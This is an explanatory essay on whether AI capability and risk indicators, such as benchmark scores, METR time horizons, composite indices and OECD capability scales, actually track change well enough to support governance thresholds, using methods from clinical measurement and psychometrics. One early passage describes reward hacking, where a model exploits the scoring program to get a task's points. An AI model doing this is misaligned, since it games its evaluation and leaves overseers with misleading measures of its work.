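# Testing whether AI capability and risk indicators track change before using them in governance

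## Tracking change as a test of an indicator

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), an indicator is a measured quantity that people use to stand for a capability or risk they cannot observe directly. For example, evaluators infer how good a language model is at programming, or how much it would help someone plan a cyberattack, from measurements such as how many test problems it solves or how often it cheats. Governments and AI companies now use indicators to decide which models need extra safeguards, when to test again and, lately, whether progress has become too fast. An indicator may work well for one of these decisions and badly for another. In particular, an indicator that ranks today's models correctly may still misstate how much models have changed since last year.

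### Five kinds of indicator

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) describes an indicator as a measure, derived from observed facts, that can reveal relative positions, such as one country's standing against another's. If evaluated at regular intervals, it can also "point out the direction of change". The direction of change does not show its speed, however, and inferences from the observed facts can be wrong whether the indicator is used to compare positions or to track change. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality, and so carries existing gender pay gaps into hiring and promotion decisions.

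The most familiar AI indicator is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. One example is a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much sooner than a human would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times come from people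 who are skilled but new to the particular job. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A composite index combines many measurements. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

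The remaining two kinds concern conduct. A rate of misbehaviour is the share of test runs in which a model does something it should not, such as exploiting the scoring program to get the points for a task. Evaluators call this reward hacking, and METR has people check suspect runs for it. An incident count tallies events outside the laboratory, such as the 2026 hacking incidents involving AI agents that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions.

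Each of these indicators has a level, which is its value at a given time, and a rate of change, which is how much that value changes per unit of time.

### Telling apart and following over time

Clinical researchers encountered the difference between these two readings in the 1980s, while building questionnaires on patients' quality of life. In *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, Kirshner and Guyatt (1985) distinguished instruments that discriminate between people, instruments that predict a prognosis or the result of another test, and instruments that evaluate change over time. An instrument's purpose affects each stage of its construction, from choosing the questions to checking the finished instrument. They argued that the requirements for different purposes conflict at many of those stages.

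*Measuring Health-related Quality of Life* (Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick, 1993) gives an example from thyroid disease. A questionnaire for identifying people with the disease should leave out fatigue, because too many people without the disease are also tired. But fatigue greatly affects thyroid patients' daily lives, so a questionnaire for measuring whether treatment is helping them should include it.

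An indicator can have high reliability and still miss real change. Reliability is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from true differences between subjects. Suppose the true levels in a group have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. Reliability is then 100/(100 + 4), or about 0.96, which is high, yet a one-point improvement in any single subject would be lost in the error. Testing a benchmark on AI models that range from very weak to very strong would raise its reliability in the same way, without making it better at detecting small improvements in any one model. Guyatt, Walter and Norman (1987), in *Measuring change over time*, pointed out that an instrument can be reliable without being responsive, meaning able to detect change when it has occurred, or the reverse. They wanted instruments designed mainly to measure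 change to be responsive as well as reliable and valid.

Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke later described both properties in terms of signal and noise. For telling people apart, the signal is the difference between people. For following them over time, the signal is the change in scores among people who have really improved or deteriorated, and the noise is the variation in scores among people whose condition has stayed the same.

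An indicator can miss change when scores reach the top or bottom of its scale. Guyatt and colleagues describe hospital patients who already had the lowest possible score on a general health questionnaire and who reported over the following year that their health had become worse. Their scores could not fall any further to reflect the decline. AI tests more often fail at the top of the scale, through saturation, when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

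The clinical framework requires evidence of responsiveness for instruments that measure change, but only evidence of reliability for instruments that tell people apart. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, thought this asymmetry was a mistake. Using data from the Health Survey for England, Hankins found that a 12-item questionnaire with a respectable reliability of 0.88 made only 63% of the distinctions between people that it could have made. Evidence that an instrument has one property is therefore poor evidence that it has another.

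All of this applies to AI by analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that a trend in AI usually combines results from different models, whereas a patient is the same person at both visits.

### A correct ranking with a wrong speed

In a hypothetical example, four models are released a year apart, and their true capability rises by ten units a year on a scale where ten units always represent the same amount of improvement. Evaluators cannot see these values, but they have two tests, one with mostly easy questions and one with mostly hard ones.

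| Model | True capability | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 30% | 2% |
| Year 2 | 20 | 60% | 7% |
| Year 3 | 30 | 80% | 22% |
| Year 4 | 40 | 90% | 52% |

Both tests rank the models perfectly, but neither shows that the pace of progress was constant. On the easy test, the yearly gain shrinks from 30 points to 20 and then 10, so progress seems to have slowed to a third of its initial pace. On the hard test, the gain grows from 5 points to 15 and then 30, so progress seems to have sped up sixfold. A regulator with a rule to act when the pace doubles would act if it used the hard test but not if it used the easy one.

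Checking the ranking further would not have exposed the error. Any increasing function of the true values keeps the four models in order, but depending on the function, the last gain can be any positive multiple of the first.

Test builders have reasons to make something like the hard test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, notes that benchmarks often consist of tasks selected because current models do badly on them compared with humans, and gives Humanity's Last Exam as one example. Scores on such a test tend to start near the floor and may then climb steeply, whatever the pace of underlying progress.

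When METR (2026) moved its time horizon measurements to a new set of tasks and new testing software, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. METR describes this as 20% more rapid, but the difference in doublings per year is 26%. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

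GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 kept their order, but the gap between them shrank. On the old tasks, GPT-5 stood at 2 hours 17 minutes and Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, at 4 hours 49 minutes, a gap of slightly more than one doubling. Applying METR's percentages gives roughly three and a half hours and five hours twenty minutes, a gap of about six-tenths of a doubling. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the confidence interval, so the two sets of tasks do not directly contradict each other. They still show that two sets of tasks can give the same ranking of models but different estimates of how fast capability is growing.

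The chosen success rate also matters. Opus 4.5 set a record time horizon at a 50% success rate, but at 80% its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. METR finds that the two trends are very similar over the longer run, so the choice matters more when judging the latest model than when judging several years of data.

### What governance does with indicators

Indicators have three uses in governance: setting a threshold on an indicator's level, deciding when to test again, and setting a threshold on how fast the indicator changes.

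A threshold on an indicator's level is the oldest and simplest of these. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a threshold as a point, fixed in advance, above which further safety measures become necessary. The EU AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and places stricter duties on its provider, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use such compute thresholds only as an initial filter, because computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk estimates still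 too unreliable to decide by on their own.

A level threshold only requires knowing which side of the line a model falls on at a given time. An indicator can mismeasure the speed of progress and still place the model on the correct side, provided it does not reach its ceiling before the line.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues included options for checks before and during training, before and after deployment, at regular intervals and whenever a new version appears. Re-testing at regular intervals implicitly assumes a rate of capability growth. Time horizons would grow about 2.2-fold in six months if they doubled every 165 days, and about 2.6-fold if they doubled every 131 days. A developer who wanted to test once per doubling would have to re-test almost five weeks sooner under the faster estimate. Some developers may prefer to re-test after a trigger, such as a set increase in training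 compute since the last test. They then don't need to choose an interval, but the test comes too late if capability grows while the trigger quantity does not change.

A threshold on the pace of AI progress depends entirely on whether the indicator behind it tracks change. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that AECI scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company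 stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. It also acknowledged that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. An unusually slow baseline would inflate the ratio that the decision depends on without changing the ranking of the models.

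### Whether any standard demands evidence of tracking

Guyatt, Walter and Norman argued that anyone who wants to use a clinical instrument designed to measure change should first have to show that it tracks change. No known standard or framework requires this for AI indicators used in these ways.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* comes closest to saying that indicators should track change. It calls benchmarks that can "accurately track and forecast AI capabilities" the foundation of responsible governance, but this is an aim, and the paper leaves open what evidence would be enough to show that a benchmark meets it. Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts about eight qualities that thresholds might need: being verifiable, future-proof, justified, enforceable, internationally harmonised, quantitative and easy to communicate, and accounting for uncertainties. None of these requires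 the measure behind a threshold to change when the capability changes. Jacobs, writing about measurement in AI governance, discusses several kinds of validity and also test-retest reliability, which is whether a repeated measurement gives a similar result. This covers a measure's stability when nothing has changed, but not its sensitivity to change.

Company practice is at an even earlier stage. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers measurable risk indicators and their thresholds. A company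 that has not said which measurement would trigger which safeguard has little reason to show that the measurement tracks change.

None of these works reviews the general standards clause by clause, so one of those standards may contain a relevant provision. These standards include the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

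The omission could matter legally. The EU's Code requires its signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a framework sets a threshold on the pace of progress, a dispute over whether the company has kept to it may depend on whether an index tracks changes in capability. No one has shown that these rules require the company to have checked this.

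## Criteria for an indicator that detects change

Drug regulation already has the kind of requirement that AI governance lacks. Many drug trials use questionnaires on which patients report their own pain, fatigue or breathlessness. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009, explains what the agency reviews before a company may put such results on a drug's label. Besides reliability and validity, the FDA looks for "ability to detect change", meaning evidence that scores change over time in patients whose condition has changed. Those patients should resemble the ones in the trial. If patients have clearly changed but their scores have not, the FDA doubts either the questionnaire's sensitivity or its validity. It also doubts the validity of a questionnaire whose scores respond to changes in something other than what it is meant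 to measure. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks losing the claim on its label.

A similar rule for AI would not accept evidence from old, weak models as proof that a benchmark can track the newest ones.

The tests that could show whether an indicator detects change come from clinical measurement and from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. COSMIN, an international group of health researchers, has standardised many of the terms. The calculations for measurement error apply directly to AI, while the rest applies by analogy.

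### Error when nothing has changed

To find an instrument's retest reliability, researchers measure the same subjects twice during a period in which the subjects have not changed. They usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = V<sub>subjects</sub> / (V<sub>subjects</sub> + V<sub>occasions</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

V<sub>subjects</sub> is the variance from true differences between subjects, V<sub>occasions</sub> is the variance from shifts that affect all subjects equally between the two occasions, and V<sub>error</sub> is the remaining variance. Some versions of the ICC omit V<sub>occasions</sub>, which makes them unsuitable for tracking change. Suppose new testing software retries failed tasks, which adds five points to every model's score. The differences between models stay the same, so an ICC without V<sub>occasions</sub> could still be 1, even though comparing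 the two runs would show five points of apparent progress. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes the version that includes V<sub>occasions</sub>, called absolute agreement, and notes that it can compare two measurement occasions as well as two raters.

For AI, the data would come from repeated runs of the same frozen models. In some ways these models suit the purpose better than patients, who can recover, deteriorate or remember the first test.

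The two runs should differ in whatever ways real evaluations differ, or the error will look too small. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that reversing the order of questions can substantially alter a language model's answers to a personality questionnaire. Caban cites an experiment in which AI agents performed retail tasks and a second language model played the customer. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

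### The smallest change that exceeds the error

Reliability has no units, so it does not show how many points of change are enough to take seriously. The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts it back into points, using the standard deviation (SD) of scores among subjects and the reliability r:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

The minimal detectable change at 95% confidence is then

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 2.77 × SEM

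The formula includes √2 because both measurements contain error. For the earlier example test, with a reliability of 0.96 and an error of 2 points, the minimal detectable change is 5.5 points.

The error in a benchmark score can be estimated from the score and the number of questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 500 questions drawn at random from a much larger pool. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Two runs with separately drawn questions must therefore differ by 1.96 × √2 × 1.8, or about 5 points, to exceed the margin of error at 95% confidence, so a rise from 80% to 84% would not be enough.

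If the detection threshold is 5 points, a real improvement of 5 points would go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the observed difference below the threshold as above it. An improvement must be about 7 points to be detected four times out of five.

Using the same questions in both runs lowers these figures. A question that is hard in the first run is also hard in the second, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. If c is the correlation, across questions, between answering correctly in one run and answering correctly in the other, the standard error of the difference is

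√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − c) / 500)

Suppose the model gets the same 70% of the questions right in every run, the same 10% wrong, and the remaining 20% right half the time. Its average score is still 80%, but only its results on the 100 unstable questions can change between runs. The correlation c is then about 0.69, and the minimal detectable change falls from 5 points to 2.8. If the evaluator asks every question 20 times in each run and averages the results, the minimal detectable change falls to about 0.6 points. Collecting that many answers is practical, at least with smaller models, since *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 from each model for each question.

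The gain in precision applies only to those 500 questions. A new model may improve a lot on some questions and not at all on others, and a different sample might have contained fewer of the ones it improved on. Repeating the same questions does not reduce this uncertainty.

### The dispute over change scores

In *How we should measure "change": or should we?* (1970), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby argued against measuring change by subtracting an earlier score from a later one, partly because such differences are often much less reliable than the scores themselves.

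Suppose a test has reliability r on both occasions, the scores are equally spread out each time, errors on the two occasions are unrelated, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of p. If the variance of the scores is 1, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − p). Error accounts for 2(1 − r) of this, which leaves 2(r − p) for true differences in change. The reliability of a difference is therefore

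(r − p) / (1 − p)

If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between the two rounds of scores is 0.8, the reliability of the measured gains is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half the variance in measured gains is therefore noise, even though the test is very reliable.

Regression to the mean also distorts change scores. People who scored low the first time partly through bad luck will tend to score higher the second time, even if they haven't changed. A similar error occurs when a developer tests several versions of a model and reports the best score. If five versions are equally capable and their scores have independent errors of 1.8 points, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. Cronbach and Furby advised researchers to reframe most questions about gains to avoid needing change scores.

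The statistician David Rogosa and his colleagues replied in *A growth curve approach to the measurement of change* (1982) and *Demonstrating the reliability of the difference score in the measurement of change* (1983) that the reliability of a difference shows how well a test distinguishes subjects who gained more from subjects who gained less. If every subject gains exactly ten points, the reliability is zero however precisely the test measures the gain, because the subjects' gains don't differ. The difference between a subject's two scores is still an unbiased estimate of the true change.

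They also objected to the assumption that scores are equally spread out on both occasions. When strong subjects pull ahead of weak ones, the spread grows. If the standard deviation doubles from the first occasion to the second, while the reliability of the scores stays at 0.9 and the correlation between occasions at 0.8, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.72.

Rogosa's reply is more relevant to a rule about the pace of AI progress, because such a rule depends on how much models have improved. The minimal detectable change is the right check on that. The reliability of differences matters when a regulator wants to know which company is advancing fastest. If the companies' models are improving at nearly the same rate, a benchmark may measure their shared improvement well and still be useless for ranking the companies by speed.

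Cronbach and Furby also objected that the same test may measure different things on different occasions, which better statistics on differences cannot correct. For example, an arithmetic problem may test a young child's reasoning but only an older child's memory.

### Whether the test still measures the same thing

Psychometricians call the absence of this problem measurement invariance. Consider an index of AI capability built from several tests. The expected score on each test is

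score = τ + λ × ability

where the slope λ is how much the score rises for each unit of ability, and the intercept τ is the score at zero ability.

Configural invariance means the same tests measure the same ability in both periods. It fails if, for example, a set of programming problems originally measured reasoning but now mostly measures how well models use a search tool.

Metric invariance also requires each test's slope λ to stay the same. If the slope changes, one unit of improvement adds a different number of points in 2026 than in 2024.

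Scalar invariance requires the intercept τ to stay the same as well, so that two models of equal ability have the same expected score whatever year they were tested. Comparing average levels across time depends on this. Leaked questions can violate it. In the benchmark of 500 questions, suppose a quarter are in a new model's training data and the model answers all of them correctly. Without the leak, it would have missed 20% of those 125 questions, so it gains 25 correct answers, or 5 points. This gain is as large as the minimal detectable change for separately drawn questions, even though the model's ability has not improved.

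Analysts test invariance by fitting a statistical model to data from both periods. They first let the slopes and intercepts differ between periods, then force the slopes to be equal, and then the intercepts too. If the fit becomes much worse when the slopes or intercepts are forced to be equal, that form of invariance does not hold. For questions marked right or wrong, analysts can use item response theory to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak subjects, then check whether either estimate has changed between periods.

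Measurement invariance is harder to test for AI models than for people. Psychologists typically have hundreds of subjects or more, whereas AI evaluators often have a few dozen models, many of them closely related. The test also can't distinguish a uniform fall in difficulty from a uniform rise in ability, because both produce the same scores. If a new prompt format made every question easier by the same amount, the test would show perfect invariance, and evaluators would mistake the whole gain for an increase in ability. They need outside evidence to tell easier questions from greater ability, such as an old model's scores with the new format.

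### Responsiveness

An invariant test may still be too insensitive to detect a real improvement. COSMIN treats responsiveness, the ability to detect change, as the validity of a change in score rather than of a single score.

COSMIN says researchers should test whether an instrument detects change by comparing changes in its scores with other evidence of change. A large or statistically significant change in scores is not sufficient evidence, because it may show only that a treatment worked well or that the study had many patients.

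When a trusted standard exists, researchers can check how well the change in score separates subjects who improved from those who did not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen subject who improved has a larger change in score than a randomly chosen one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and COSMIN asks for at least 0.70. Without a trusted standard, researchers predict in advance how strongly changes on the instrument should correlate with changes on others. COSMIN suggests expecting a correlation of at least 0.5 with an instrument measuring something similar, and a much weaker correlation with one measuring something unrelated.

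For AI, evaluators would need pairs of models and evidence, independent of the indicator, that the models in each pair differ in capability. Checkpoints, copies of a single model saved at different stages of training, are the closest equivalent to one patient seen at several visits. Evaluators could also train a model on one skill and check that the indicator for that skill rises while indicators for unrelated skills barely change.

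Independent evidence that capability has changed is difficult to obtain. If it comes from another benchmark with similar questions, the indicator and the benchmark may both miss the same improvement or register the same false one. Blind expert ratings of the models' work would be more convincing, but slower and more expensive. Even if an indicator responds to changes in capability, it may not predict harm or benefit outside the laboratory.

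### How much change matters

A detectable change may be too small to matter. The minimal important change is the smallest change in score that patients consider important. Researchers estimate it by asking patients whether they feel better or worse than before, then averaging the change in score among those who say they are slightly better. Using this approach in *Measurement of health status* (1989), Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt estimated it at about half a point per question on a seven-point scale.

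The minimal detectable change depends on an instrument's error. Under COSMIN's criteria, it should be smaller than the minimal important change, which depends on what people value. Otherwise, an individual patient could improve by an important amount and no one could tell the improvement from noise.

An AI model has no experience of improvement to report, so the indicator's users have to judge how much change matters. One option is to set the threshold at the smallest rise in score that would alter a decision. To find it, evaluators could give safety experts evidence about pairs of models, with the benchmark scores hidden, and ask whether the newer model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold would be the rise at which the experts usually start to say yes. If this were 3 points, a benchmark that drew new questions for each run would need nearly 1,400 questions to detect it at 80% accuracy.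 With only 500, the developer would have to reuse the same questions or accept that the benchmark will miss some changes that matter.

### What proposals for AI evaluation test

Several researchers have proposed stricter checks on AI benchmarks. Most of their checks concern a single occasion.

Wang and colleagues proposed evaluating AI by constructs, meaning underlying abilities that explain performance on many tasks. Evaluators would identify the constructs, build tests for them and validate the tests. Validation includes checking retest reliability and predictive validity, such as whether a test of communication skill predicts user satisfaction, but neither check shows whether scores rise when the ability improves.

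In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them less similarly. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept.

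These comparisons use models' relative positions and do not directly measure change, but one finding is still relevant to it. The accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias measure that companies report for new commercial models. If it mainly reflects reasoning, it could rise from one generation of models to the next without any reduction in bias. The FDA tells drug companies to look out for measures that react in this unwanted way.

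Researchers could use the same method to test responsiveness by correlating changes between successive models instead of rankings. They would have little data, because the 53 models belong to 31 families, which leaves at most 22 steps from one model to the next within a family. Some of those steps may be between different sizes of the same generation. With 22 steps, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.76. Desai and colleagues have published their results question by question, so others could at least try this.

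Caban examines how errors accumulate in tests of AI agents as evaluators write tasks, simulate users and judge results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban selected the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field. For scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Raters who share a bias can still reach that level, and if the bias shifts between two evaluations, the shift will look like progress or decline.

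Hu and colleagues come closest to testing change. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest and checked whether stronger models were more likely to answer each question correctly. A question that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the method flagged between 48% and 58% of questions, depending on the models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it flagged under 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixture of families. A 5% cut-off would flag nearly 4% of questions by chance alone, so chance could account for the questions flagged with the single family.

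The contrast on GSM8K matters for tracking progress because a record of the best AI models over several years nearly always mixes model families. But Hu and colleagues ordered their models by performance, not by release date. Their method also only flags questions for review, and it checks the direction of change but not its size.

None of these four proposals sets a minimal detectable change, a minimal important change or a test of responsiveness over time.

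### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD has built indicators for governments to use in tracking AI progress. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates AI on nine scales, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to full equivalence with humans. Where no suitable tests exist, the ratings rely on expert judgement.

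The OECD wants the indicators to be "responsive", meaning that it will update them systematically. Responsiveness in COSMIN's sense would instead require evidence that the ratings change when AI capabilities do, and the design of the scales makes this doubtful.

The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024 and placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Each step is large, so AI can improve a lot within one level. Each rating also describes the best AI system of any kind. On creativity, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google introduced in 2017, earned level 3, while OECD experts considered large language models typical level 2 systems. Language models could therefore advance a full level without changing the indicator. The same is true of problem solving, where OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 and older systems that follow explicit logical rules at level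 2.

The report is also unclear about how much of a level's description a system must meet. In one chapter, the system must have "most aspects" of the capability described, but in another, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of it. This matters for the language scale, where the experts placed language models at the border between levels 2 and 3. They noted the models' invented facts and weak analytical reasoning, then chose level 3 because the models met most of the description. A stricter panel could have chosen level 2. If different panels rated AI in different years, the indicator could therefore move by a level even if AI capabilities had not changed. Asking a second panel to rate the same systems from the same evidence would show how large this risk is. The OECD had 25 researchers review the framework and its scales, but such a review doesn't show whether a second panel would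 give the same ratings.

An indicator cannot register progress if nobody updates it. The OECD planned to publish the first update of its AI capability indicators in early 2026 and to include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. In June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure built on the indicators but no updated ratings. If time horizons continued to double every 131 days, as METR estimated for models since 2023, they grew about twentyfold between November 2024 and June 2026, though they cover a much narrower range of abilities than the OECD's scales.

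The new measure gives the ratings a more direct role in policy. The OECD working paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) calculates the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the measure covers roughly 900 occupations, and the gap has effectively closed for office and administrative support workers. Any error in the nine ratings can affect the results for many occupations.

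Because the indicators compare AI with human abilities, which change slowly, a level should keep its meaning longer than a benchmark score does. The OECD may lose some of this advantage when it revises the scales. It has noted that the scales are inconsistent about how hard it will be to stop language models from inventing facts, and that a later version may need to resolve this. If it publishes new ratings on revised scales, readers will not know whether a changed level comes from the AI systems or the scales. Rating the 2024 systems again on the new scales would solve this problem.

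The OECD says the indicators are too broad for judging particular applications and better suited to spotting larger shifts in work and education. They may serve that purpose over a decade or more. But they have only five levels, and AI has been rated on them once, so they cannot yet support any claim about how fast AI is progressing.

### Data needed to test an AI indicator

| Criterion | Test | AI data required |
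|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability | ICC that includes variance between occasions | Repeated runs of several frozen models under realistic differences in conditions |
| Minimal detectable change | 2.77 × SEM | Results for each question, with several answers per question from unchanged models |
| Reliability of a difference | (r − p)/(1 − p) if scores are equally spread on both occasions | Scores on two occasions for models from several developers, plus the test's reliability |
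| Configural invariance | The same tests measure the same ability in both periods | Results on every test for many models from each period |
| Metric invariance | Forcing slopes to be equal does not make the fit much worse | The same, with models of varied ability in each period |
| Scalar invariance | Forcing intercepts to be equal as well does not make the fit much worse | The same, plus new runs of old models to reveal shifts that affect every question |
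| Responsiveness, or the FDA's ability to detect change | Changes in score agree with independent evidence of change (AUC of at least 0.70, or correlations predicted in advance) | Checkpoints or successive models, with separate evidence of how much each improved |
| Minimal important change | Smallest change in score that alters a decision, compared with the minimal detectable change | Expert decisions about pairs of models, made without seeing the scores |

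## The scale a rate of change requires

A rule that takes effect when the rate of progress doubles compares the sizes of two changes. That comparison makes sense only if a point gained early in the record represents as much improvement as a point gained later. A score can rise whenever capability rises but not in proportion to it, so an indicator can be responsive and still be unfit for such a rule.

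### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. An ordinal scale only ranks things. The OECD's five levels of AI capability are ordinal, since no one has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the one from level 3 to level 4. The five levels could be renumbered as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51 without losing any information.

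On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature by one constant and adds another, which leaves the relative sizes of differences unchanged. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one length twice another. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

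"Twice as capable" would require a ratio scale, but "improving twice as fast" requires only an interval scale. Suppose an indicator rises by a points a year in a baseline period and by b points a year afterwards. Converting every score x to mx + c changes the two rates to ma and mb, and their ratio is still b/a. An ordinal scale also permits replacing x with any increasing function f(x). The ratio of the rates then becomes approximately

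(b/a) × f′(x<sub>2</sub>) / f′(x<sub>1</sub>)

where f′ is the slope of the function, x<sub>1</sub> is a typical score in the baseline period and x<sub>2</sub> is a typical score later. The second factor can be any positive number, which is why the easy and hard tests in the earlier example gave opposite verdicts on the pace.

Some comparisons of speed require only that models be ranked in order of capability. If one company took twelve months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5, and another took six, the second was faster on any scale that ranks the models the same way. But the best models in the world pass through each range of capability only once, so comparing times over the same range can't show whether the frontier has accelerated.

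### Three verdicts from the same results

Suppose the best model's accuracy on a fixed test is 50%, 73.1% and 88.1% in three successive years. These results can also be expressed as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) or as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
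| Accuracy | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 23.1 points | 15.0 points | 0.65 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Depending on the scale used, the pace of progress fell by a third, stayed constant or nearly tripled. A rule that takes effect when the pace doubles would do so only if it defined pace in terms of odds.

Collecting more data would not show which row is right. Accuracy suits someone who gives a model a fixed set of equally valuable tasks and counts how many it completes. The odds equal the average number of tasks a model completes before its first failure, which matters more to someone who leaves it running unattended.

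Real claims about AI progress also require choosing a scale. *METR Time Horizons* reports that growth in time horizons rose from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold, which it calls "twice as fast in log space". A one-hour horizon would gain 2.3 hours in a year at the old pace and 9 hours at the new one, so growth measured in hours is about four times as fast.

### Lewis's case against every available scale

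Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no vertical scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Epoch's index has climbed in a nearly straight line, while time horizons have curved steeply upwards. Lewis contends that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, neither of which measures capability.

For an indicator to have equal units of capability, the score must be proportional to what the test measures, which must be proportional to what people care about. A ranking requires only a looser relationship between them. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better. Sprint times are easier to interpret, because someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.

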